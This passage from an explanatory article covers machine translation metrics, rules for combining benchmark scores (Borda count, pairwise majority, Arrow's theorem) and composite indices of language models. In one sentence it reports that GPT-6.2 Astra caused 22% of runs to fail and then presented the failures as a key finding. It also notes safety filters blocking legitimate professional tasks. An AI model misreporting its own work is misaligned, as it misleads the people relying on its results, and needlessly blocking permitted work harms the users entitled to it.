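| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | joint 12th |
| English–Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 18th |

Shy-hunyuan-MT placed seventh or better for every language pair except Arabic and Bhojpuri, and its median place over all 16 pairs was fourth, which is remarkable for a model with only 7 billion parameters. For 10 pairs, it was also the best "constrained" system, a category limited to systems with at most 20 billion parameters that consist of openly available models and data. For English–Chinese, it scored more than four points above Gemini and six above the human translator, though the raters for that pair agreed with one another much less than the Arabic raters did (0.23).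 So training on the metrics may well have improved the translations, though by less than AutoRank suggested.

For Bhojpuri and Maasai, AutoRank used only chrF++, which wasn't among Shy-hunyuan-MT's known training signals. In Bhojpuri, the system ranked 21st of 35 on chrF++ and last among the systems people rated. In Maasai, it ranked first on chrF++, but its human score was 4.8, against Gemini's 9.8. Training on learned metrics can't directly explain that first place. The Maasai human scores don't show much either way, though, since even the human translator got only 9.6.

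The automatic ranking became public before the human results, which *Preliminary Ranking* said would replace it. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported that Tencent's new models had taken first place at WMT2025 in 30 of 31 language pairs, but its opening account did not mention that the ranking was automatic.

### How often the metrics disagreed

If five metrics disagree about a translation, at least some of them must be wrong. Kocmi and colleagues measured how often the metrics disagreed on single paragraphs. For each paragraph and each metric, they sorted the systems by score and divided them into ten groups, or deciles. The spread of a translation is the difference between its highest and lowest decile across the metrics. A translation in decile 9 on XCOMET and decile 3 on CometKiwi, with the other metrics in between, has a spread of 6.

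The table below covers about 370,000 translated paragraphs. The last column shows what five metrics would produce if each assigned the deciles independently at random.

| Spread | Share of translated paragraphs | Five unrelated metrics |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 55.7% | 94.3% |
| At least 8 | 5.8% | 35.3% |

The metrics therefore agree far more than they would by chance, but for more than half of the translations, at least two metrics place the same translation four or more deciles apart. Some of these disagreements are less serious than they look, because with about 40 systems, a decile contains only four. When many translations are nearly equal in quality, a tiny difference in score can move one of them by several deciles.

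In the larger disagreements, XCOMET and Command A were the pair most often at opposite ends, and the two LLM judges were the pair least often there. Kocmi and colleagues checked whether these disagreements were linked to source copying or output in the wrong language but found no consistent pattern.

### Why different metrics share errors

Frequent disagreement on single paragraphs might seem reassuring because, as noted earlier, averaging reduces independent errors. But it does much less about errors that the metrics share. If k metrics each have an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

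s × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k).

If the errors of five metrics each have a standard deviation of s = 2, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.89 when the errors are independent and 1.55 when their pairwise correlation is 0.5. If all five metrics score standard Arabic 10 points too high, the average is also 10 points too high, however many paragraphs the test set contains.

Metrics are likely to share errors because developers train most learned metrics on similar human ratings and build them from similar language models. LLM judges work differently, but they can miss the same mistakes, and developers of translation systems can use them in training too. The organisers included LLM judges partly to counter the bias towards systems that choose among candidate translations, but noted in *Preliminary Ranking* that some participants had trained on the same judging method.

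Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tested how far optimising for one metric also raises the others, which they call metric interference. They had the translation model Tower-v2-7B write 20 candidates for each source text and used a metric to pick one, by a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It treats the other candidates as references and picks the candidate with the highest average score against them. These are the results for English–Chinese, with ordinary greedy decoding for comparison:

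| How the translation was picked | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| With COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| With BLEURT (another learned metric) | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Picking translations with COMET raised their COMET scores, as expected, but also their CometKiwi and MetricX scores. A developer who used COMET to pick translations and MetricX to check the result would conclude that the improvement was real. The chrF score fell, which is evidence against that conclusion, although chrF also penalises good rewording. In earlier studies, people preferred translations picked this way to greedy ones, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than the learned metrics indicate.

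The distortion is clearer in the paragraph scores. Pombal and colleagues compared translations picked with COMET to greedy ones and found that where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points. They saw a similar distortion between COMET and human scores in data from the 2024 contest. Picking Chinese–English translations with the LLM judge Prometheus 2 also raised that judge's average score from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved a second judge's score, while both COMET and chrF fell.

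Using metrics only to select training data had a milder effect. Models did best on the metric that had selected their data and on closely related metrics, but they also scored higher than models trained on a random sample on most metrics, including the overlap metrics. The bias mainly made it hard to tell which selection metric was best.

A common precaution is to select translations with one metric and evaluate them with others. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selected translations with one version of CometKiwi, evaluated them with five other metrics, and added a human evaluation for English–Japanese. The human evaluation is the most useful part because two of the five metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, rose in the COMET experiment.

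Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the COMET scores of systems that optimised for COMET. They train a program on translations from unaffected systems to predict the COMET score from other metrics' scores, then replace the affected systems' COMET scores with its predictions. On the 2024 test set, the corrected scores ranked systems more accurately than that year's AutoRank for most language pairs. But the evaluator has to know which metric each system optimised for, and the method can't correct an error that all the metrics share, as may have happened with the Arabic dialect.

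### What WMT changed in 2026

In March 2026, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the organisers would stop using automatic metrics to choose systems for human evaluation and would have people evaluate all of them. WMT (2026) made an exception for obviously broken systems and dropped the preliminary automatic ranking.

The old selection could easily have excluded a good system. In the Arabic ranking, Command A was 15th, but human raters placed it second among the machine systems. They did not rate the next two systems in the ranking, AyaExpanse-32B and ONLINE-W, so nobody knows how those would have done.

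Rating everything takes more effort, so the organisers planned two ways to reduce it. Dynamic sampling gives weaker systems fewer and fewer ratings as the evaluation goes on. This makes their scores less precise but leaves more ratings for the systems competing for the top places. The other method is contrastive ESA, the side-by-side rating that Zouhar and colleagues tested.

Contrastive ESA shows several translations at once and also changes the scale. Raters choose a score in steps of 5, with a description for each range. For example, a score of 85 or more means the translation conveys the complete meaning and reads perfectly naturally. When raters saw only one translation at a time, the new scale reduced the average difference between two raters from 15.9 points with ordinary ESA to 13.4, although rating a segment took slightly longer.

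Showing translations together can make an average translation look worse beside an excellent one, but Zouhar and colleagues found that this bias was very small. The position of a translation on the screen made hardly any difference. Since raters still give each translation a score out of 100, the organisers can average the scores as before and don't need a statistical model to turn comparisons into a ranking.

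The conference met in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the main results paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". A second paper tested how well automatic metrics agreed with the new human scores. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Tencent team that built Shy-hunyuan-MT, reproduces some of that second paper's results. The figures below are averages over eight language pairs. The system column shows how well a metric orders pairs of systems, taking into account how certain each comparison is. The segment column shows how well it predicts differences between translations of the same text. The best possible value in both columns is 1.

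| Metric | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

chrF, which measures character overlap, ranked systems better than all three COMET metrics, including XCOMET-XXL, the one used to train Shy-hunyuan-MT. A year earlier, *Preliminary Ranking* had described metrics like chrF as repeatedly shown to correlate poorly with human judgements. chrF may have done better partly because developers have had years to train on COMET and related metrics and little reason to train on chrF. The new references may also have helped chrF. WMT based them on machine translations, so they could resemble the systems' outputs more closely than translations written from scratch would.

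LLM judges now lead the table, so developers have a reason to optimise for them next. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They generated a pool of candidate translations for each source text, had LLM judges compare them in pairs, and submitted the candidate with the most votes. Tencent's team built its own judge, TransRubric, which it uses as the main metric for its new models and recommends for guiding their development.

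TransRubric averages the scores given by two models, one of which, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also tested in *Hy-MT3*. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first on TransRubric with an average of 94.1, two points ahead of the next system. The same system came fourth when GPT-OSS-120B judged the same tests.

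## Combining metrics by wins or votes

AutoRank had to put five metrics on a common scale before averaging them. An evaluator can skip that step by treating each metric as a voter that ranks the systems, then combining the rankings. The metrics' units don't matter because the rule uses only which system scored higher. A benchmark with many tasks can also treat each task as a voter. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call benchmarks that average scores "cardinal" and those that use only the rankings "ordinal".

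### Mean win rate, Borda count and pairwise majority

A system's win rate on a metric is the share of the other systems it beats. Its mean win rate is the average of its win rates over all metrics.

The Borda count gives a system n − 1 points for first place among n systems, n − 2 for second place, and so on down to 0 for last place, and adds up the points over all metrics. If there are no ties,

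mean win rate = Borda points / (number of metrics × (n − 1)),

so the two rules always produce the same ranking.

Pairwise majority compares two systems at a time. A beats B if more metrics prefer A to B than B to A. (Evaluators can also fit a statistical model to pairwise wins, such as the Bradley–Terry model in a later section.)

### A new system can change the winner

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and two systems. System A does better on three tasks and system B on two, so A ranks first with a win rate of 0.6. When system C is added, the order from best to worst is A, B, C on those three tasks and B, C, A on the other two.

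| System | Borda points | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.2 |

B now wins, although the order of A and B on each task hasn't changed. B beats C on all five tasks and A beats C on only three, so adding C helps B more. Pairwise majority still ranks A above B, by three tasks to two, because C's results don't affect that comparison.

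C ranks directly below B on every task, as a slightly weaker version of B would. B's developer could therefore have taken first place by submitting such a version.

Borda's result has some basis, because B is two places ahead of A wherever it leads, while A is never more than one place ahead of B. This might mean that B's leads are larger, but the number of places between two systems depends on which other systems are in the pool.

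Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with real models in *Beyond Arrow*. They used results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from HELM, a benchmark by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. For high-school world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank on response time but not GPT-3.5's. They found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

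### Majorities can form a cycle

Pairwise majority has a different problem. Suppose three metrics order the systems like this:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on metrics 1 and 3, B beats C on metrics 1 and 2, and C beats A on metrics 2 and 3. Whichever system we rank first, another beats it on two of the three metrics. The Borda count gives each system 3 points.

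*Beyond Arrow* has a real example, from the MMLU questions on formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched every combination of three of the six metrics and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

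Almost everyone choosing between these models would pick GPT-4, which leads GPT-3.5 by 25 points in accuracy and trails it by only 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes. Pairwise majority gives GPT-3.5 two votes for its trivial advantages and GPT-4 one vote for its large one. Ignoring the size of differences avoids having to compare different units, but it discards information that a user would want.

Voting also does not help when most of the metrics share an error. In Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT would still have beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro in a vote, by three metrics to two.

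### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has some such defect. With at least two metrics and at least three systems, no rule that turns the metrics' orderings into one ranking can meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of orderings. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking of all the systems, possibly with ties but without cycles. |
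| Weak Pareto | If every metric prefers A to B, then A ranks above B. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B. |
| Non-dictatorship | No single metric always decides, whatever the others show. |

A simpler version with three metrics shows where the conflict comes from. It replaces non-dictatorship with a stronger condition, that the rule treats all metrics alike and all systems alike. IIA then requires the rule to settle every two-to-one split the same way, either for the majority, for the minority, or as a tie. In the cyclic example above, following the majority puts A above B, B above C and C above A, and following the minority reverses the cycle.

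The remaining possibility is a tie. Suppose two metrics give the order A, B, C and the third gives B, C, A. A then ties with both B and C, so B and C should tie with each other. But all three metrics rank B above C, so weak Pareto requires the combined ranking to do the same. Arrow's theorem shows that the conflict remains even if the rule favours some metrics over others, as long as no single metric always decides the ranking.

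Every ordinal rule for combining benchmark metrics therefore violates at least one condition. Mean win rate and the Borda count violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), pairwise majority violates social ordering, and ranking by one favourite metric is a dictatorship.

The theorem doesn't establish how often a rule will fail on real data. It also doesn't apply to average scores, as Zhang and Hardt point out, because an average uses more than the orderings. If the scales are fixed, a new system can't change the order of two others by average score. The reversal under min–max normalisation came from rescaling the metrics to fit the pool. But with averages, units matter again, since multiplying one metric by ten can change the winner.

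### How *Beyond Arrow* avoids the impossibility

Universal domain is a strong assumption for benchmarks because real metrics often follow patterns. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate but slower. With three or more metrics, pairwise majority always satisfies weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship, so it meets every condition except universal domain if the data never produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues examined three patterns that rule out cycles, two of them only when the number of metrics is odd.

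Orderings are single-peaked if the systems can be arranged in a line, say from small to large, so that each metric ranks one system highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This prevents a stalemate because one system beats every other by majority. If the metrics are sorted by where their top-ranked systems are in the line, the winner is the middle metric's top-ranked system. The middle metric and all the metrics after it rank this system above any system to its left, and together they form a majority. By the same reasoning, it also beats any system to its right.

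With three systems, orderings are single-peaked if at least one system never comes last. The cyclic example doesn't meet this condition, because each system comes last once. The MMLU questions on human ageing do meet it. One version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, another ranked first on length, and GPT-3.5 ranked first on time. The version that ranked first on length came second on the other two metrics, so it beat each rival on two of the three metrics.

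In the second pattern, group separability, any set of systems can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though which group ranks higher may differ between metrics. This can happen when some systems are both slower and less accurate than the rest. The third pattern, distance restriction, requires any two metrics to disagree about the order of at most one pair of systems.

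To see how common the patterns are, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics and tested each combination on all 57 MMLU subjects. At least one pattern held for every subject in 46.5% of the combinations. Much depended on the metrics. These are the results for sets of three:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority without cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
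| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics were four versions of exact match that differ in how much extra text or odd formatting they tolerate. Combining three of them by vote almost always gives a consistent result, but any one of them would have given nearly the same ranking. Voting is therefore most likely to avoid the problem in Arrow's theorem when the metrics already agree and evaluators have the least need to combine them.

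Most of the model sets were also small, and small sets rarely produce cycles. With three models and three metrics, even random orderings avoid cycles 94.4% of the time. The one set of nine models is better evidence that the metrics' orderings have real structure. With three metrics, it avoided cycles in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random orderings.

The patterns are sufficient but not necessary, so an evaluator can also check for cycles directly. Gordienko and colleagues did this for MMLU with accuracy, time and length, and for PMLB and OpenML, two collections of tests for ordinary classification programs:

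| Result | MMLU | PMLB | OpenML |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one pattern holds | 65% | 27% | 5% |
| Majority gives a full ranking | 81% | 81% | 50% |
| One system beats every other | 84% | 95% | 76% |

If no system beats all the others, one recommendation is to report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. The user can then choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most, such as accuracy. None of these tests used metrics of text quality, so it is still unknown how often comparisons based on fluency, adequacy and diversity form cycles.

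### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt asked how easily irrelevant changes can upset the rankings of existing benchmarks. They expected more trouble where the tasks disagree more, and measured the disagreement as

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n² × (m³ − m)),

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of systems. To get S, add up each system's ranks over all tasks, then sum the squared differences between these totals and their average. If three tasks all give the order A, B, C, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, S is 18, and diversity is 0. In the cyclic example, every total is 6, so S is 0 and diversity is 1.

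For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a system's expected score becomes

α × score + (1 − α) × chance score.

The systems stay in the same order on that task but the gaps between them shrink, which affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying the task's weight by α. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the values of α, usually down to 0.01, that changed the overall ranking the most. Across seven real benchmarks and three constructed for comparison, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs of systems that changed order and 0.77 with the largest change in any system's rank. On GLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16, 11% of pairs changed order, compared with 54% on the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard, which has a diversity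 of 0.82.

Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because no choice of weights can change the ranking if every task ranks the models the same way. Cutting a task's weight to 1% also nearly removes it, and a benchmark of varied tasks should give a different ranking when most of them are removed. The result of a milder test is more worrying. When α could go no lower than 0.5, so that no task counted more than twice as much as another, one of the Open LLM Leaderboard's 100 models still moved by about 45 places.

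For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the systems and then added whichever of the others disturbed that ranking the most. The correlations with diversity were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50. In over half of the 11 benchmarks, at least one top system moved by half the length of the ranking or more. That can be a small shift, because seven of the benchmarks covered only 26 systems each. Their top fifth has about five members, so half the length of that ranking is two places.

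### HELM's change of rule

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) reported mean win rates in *HELM Lite* because its tasks had different metrics, such as exact match for exam questions and BLEU for translation. They called averaging these metrics "dubious semantically", but acknowledged that win rates depend on the full set of models in the comparison.

In 2025, a new edition, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: mean win rates depend on which models are in the pool and are sensitive to small variations in the task scores.

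The results of HELM Long Context, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, illustrate the second reason. The benchmark tests 11 models on five tasks with very long inputs and ranks them by mean score. The win rates in the table are calculated from the published task scores, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.65 |
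| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 mini ranks second by mean score and fifth by win rate, while Llama 4 Maverick ranks fifth and second. Some of the wins that produce this difference have tiny margins. On one task, three of the models scored 0.216, 0.215 and 0.214. Each 0.001 difference there counts as a full win and changes a mean win rate by 0.02, which equals the gap in win rate between Maverick and Gemini. Maverick also beats GPT-4.1 mini by pairwise majority, three tasks to two, but one of those wins is 0.161 to 0.160.

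The mean score also has a weakness, because tasks with a wider spread of scores carry more weight, as described earlier. On the summarisation task, scored with ROUGE, the models range only from 0.110 to 0.176, which can move the mean by at most 0.013. One of the question-answering tasks can move it by 0.07. A reader who cares mainly about summaries therefore learns little from the mean, and the best summariser, Llama 4 Scout, is eighth.

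### Training on the benchmark's tasks

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026) compared the rules by how well they resist a developer who trains a model on the benchmark's own tasks. For every model, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest number of tasks it would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else. The table shows the median over all models, for MMLU and for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks:

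| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

An invented example shows why mean win rate does so well. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and 22 models, and the leader averages 0.80 while a challenger averages 0.70. The challenger trails by 1.0 point in total. If it scores 0.5 on two tasks, raising both to a perfect 1.0 would tie the leader.

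Now suppose the leader's win rate is 0.9 on every task and the challenger's is 0.5. The total gap over ten tasks is 10 × 0.4 = 4. A perfect score on one task raises the challenger's win rate there by 0.5 and takes away one of the leader's 21 possible wins, which closes the gap by about 0.55. The challenger therefore needs perfect scores on eight tasks to catch up. A win rate can't exceed 1, however large the margin, so a few very high scores don't make up for mediocre results elsewhere.

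Developers have more to gain from cheating when their model is already near the top than when it is the median model, and near the top the advantage of mean win rate is less clear. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place under the mean score by training on at most five tasks, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The uncertainty ranges of the last two overlap widely. The assumption of perfect scores also favours the cheating developer, because leaked test data may improve results only partly and may make them worse on other tasks.

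### Why both findings can be right

HELM's first reason for leaving mean win rate is that changing the set of models can change the ranking even when the scores stay the same. The robustness study keeps the set of models fixed and changes one model's scores. A rule can handle one of these changes well and the other badly. Under the mean score, adding a model can't reorder the existing ones, but a few inflated scores can put a model at the top of the ranking. Mean win rate limits the effect of inflated scores, but adding a model can reorder the existing ones, and a difference of 0.001 counts as a full win.

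The safer rule therefore depends on how the benchmark is run. If the organisers choose the models themselves and keep the test questions secret, neither weaker copies nor training on the test is much of a threat, and the mean score keeps old results comparable when new models arrive. A public leaderboard that accepts any submission and uses published tasks is exposed to both. Pairwise majority may suit it better, because weaker copies of a model can't change the order of two others. Pairwise majority can produce cycles, but on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, Gordienko and colleagues found one model that beat every other by majority, so first place was not in doubt.

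## Composite indices of general-purpose language models

Someone choosing a general-purpose language model may need it to write code, analyse contracts and answer science questions, but two widely used indices give each model a single score. The testing company Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of benchmark scores, while the research group Epoch AI fits a statistical model that places language models and benchmarks on one scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but Fable did much better when Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand.

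### A weighted average of nine benchmarks

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives each of the four categories in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index a quarter of the total weight.

| Category | Benchmark | Content | Tasks or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across office programs | 657 | 5% |
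| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line tasks | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 | Hard physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% |

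A question on one benchmark can count far more toward the index than a question on another. A CritPt physics problem is worth 10/40 = 0.25 points and an HLE-Diamond question is worth 10/1,000 = 0.01, so solving one more CritPt problem offsets 25 more wrong answers on HLE-Diamond.

The benchmarks also define success differently. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each completed objective, but none if the model breaks a rule. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task and gives credit only when an answer meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 in 0.95¹³ ≈ 51% of attempts.

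AA-Briefcase needs normalisation because its results are Elo ratings. These come mostly from LLM judges who compare two models' work side by side, and a larger gap in rating means that the stronger model wins more often. The index converts them with the formula

scaled score = (Elo − 500) / 2000,

cut off at 0 and 1. An extra 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.05 to the scaled score and 0.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so later arrivals can't reorder the existing models as they can under min–max normalisation.

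Raschka lists the category scores next to the total. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model with 26 in every category would have the same total but twice the science score.

A user who ranks models by their average score must be willing to trade the categories against one another at the published weights, but needn't assume that ability has only one dimension. A laboratory that picks a model by its total also assumes that models with high totals are good at science, which is only true if scores in the different categories rise and fall together.

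### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has to cope with missing results, because nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI describes an index built from 41 benchmarks, and a plain average would penalise a model for having taken the harder ones. Epoch AI instead fits an S-shaped logistic curve for each benchmark, which has the general form

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

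Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A program estimates all of them together, looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. These are the expected scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1:

| Capability of the model | Easy benchmark (difficulty 130) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
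| 160 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |

Suppose model X has taken only the easy benchmark and model Z only the hard one, and both scored 73%. Model Y took both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Its log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), are about 2 and −1. Dividing the difference of 3 by the slope of 0.1 gives a difficulty gap of 30 points. Because X and Z had the same score, Z must be 30 points more capable than X, although they never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this "stitching" benchmarks together.

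The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. When the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

### What the single dimension leaves out

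This formula gives each model a single capability, so a more capable model should have a higher expected score on every benchmark. If one model leads in maths and another in programming, the formula has to treat at least one of those leads as noise. People would fit the scale badly, because most find simple visual puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many language models have shown the opposite pattern.

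Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths and software engineering, which show some of these differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported a general index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Astra's maths index was 170, meaning it did as well in maths as the formula predicts for a model with a general index of 170.

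The mix of benchmarks therefore matters even though the formula adjusts for difficulty. Astra's general index would have been closer to 170 if most of its known results had been in maths, and closer to 164 if most had been in software engineering. Developers can exploit this by reporting only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. It acknowledges that the index overestimates models whose developers optimise for the benchmarks, as happened with AutoRank in translation. It also acknowledges that a specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field.

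### Epoch's hand-graded comparison

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

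In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored models by the share of requirements they met on a rubric, which listed what an employee's work would have to satisfy. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but according to the paper, an employer would have rejected every one of their submissions or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable crowded so much information into a chart that it was hard to read.

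The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the ECI. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Under the all-or-nothing rule of GDP.pdf, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would both have scored zero, so the same work can produce a large gap or a tie depending on whether the graders give partial credit.

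The size of the gap is uncertain because there are few tasks. Suppose there were 11 tasks, as in October, and Fable's lead had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The 95% interval for the average lead would then run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30, it would run from −3 to 37 and include a tie. Every model failed every task partly because of which tasks were chosen. Before the October results came out, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

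A different collection of professional tasks reversed the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. GDPx has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, so the 2.9-point gap is about six tasks. Both models lost points because their safety filters blocked some of the work. Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both rankings defensible because a filter makes a model less useful but not less capable. An OpenAI model came first in both.

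A tie on the ECI could fairly summarize two models that each win one of these comparisons, but it would be a poor guide for a company whose work resembles only one of the comparisons.

### How an average hides unreliability

Even on a single benchmark, an average can hide how dependable a model is. Suppose two models both answer 97% of questions correctly. The first always gets the same 97 out of 100 right and fails the other three. The second has an independent 97% chance of success each time it answers any question. If a question counts only when the model gets it right ten times in a row, the first model still scores 97%, but the second scores about 74% (0.97¹⁰). Users can learn to avoid the kinds of questions the first model fails, but they can't predict which questions the second will get wrong.

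The Intelligence Index doesn't show whether a model solves the same tasks every time. Artificial Analysis repeats several of its benchmarks three or five times, but generally averages the attempts. This makes the score more precise, but a model that solves every task in two attempts out of three still gets the same 67% as one that always solves two thirds of the tasks and never the rest. Another of the company's benchmarks, AA-AnalystAgent, uses a stricter measure based on success in all five attempts, but it isn't part of the index.

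### How much does one factor explain?

The main argument for a single index is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank in one field predicts its rank in another fairly well.

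The psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in human mental tests in 1904 and explained it by a general factor of intelligence. One way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variance in the data behind the ECI. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, as expected of a general capability. In human test batteries, the first component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variance.

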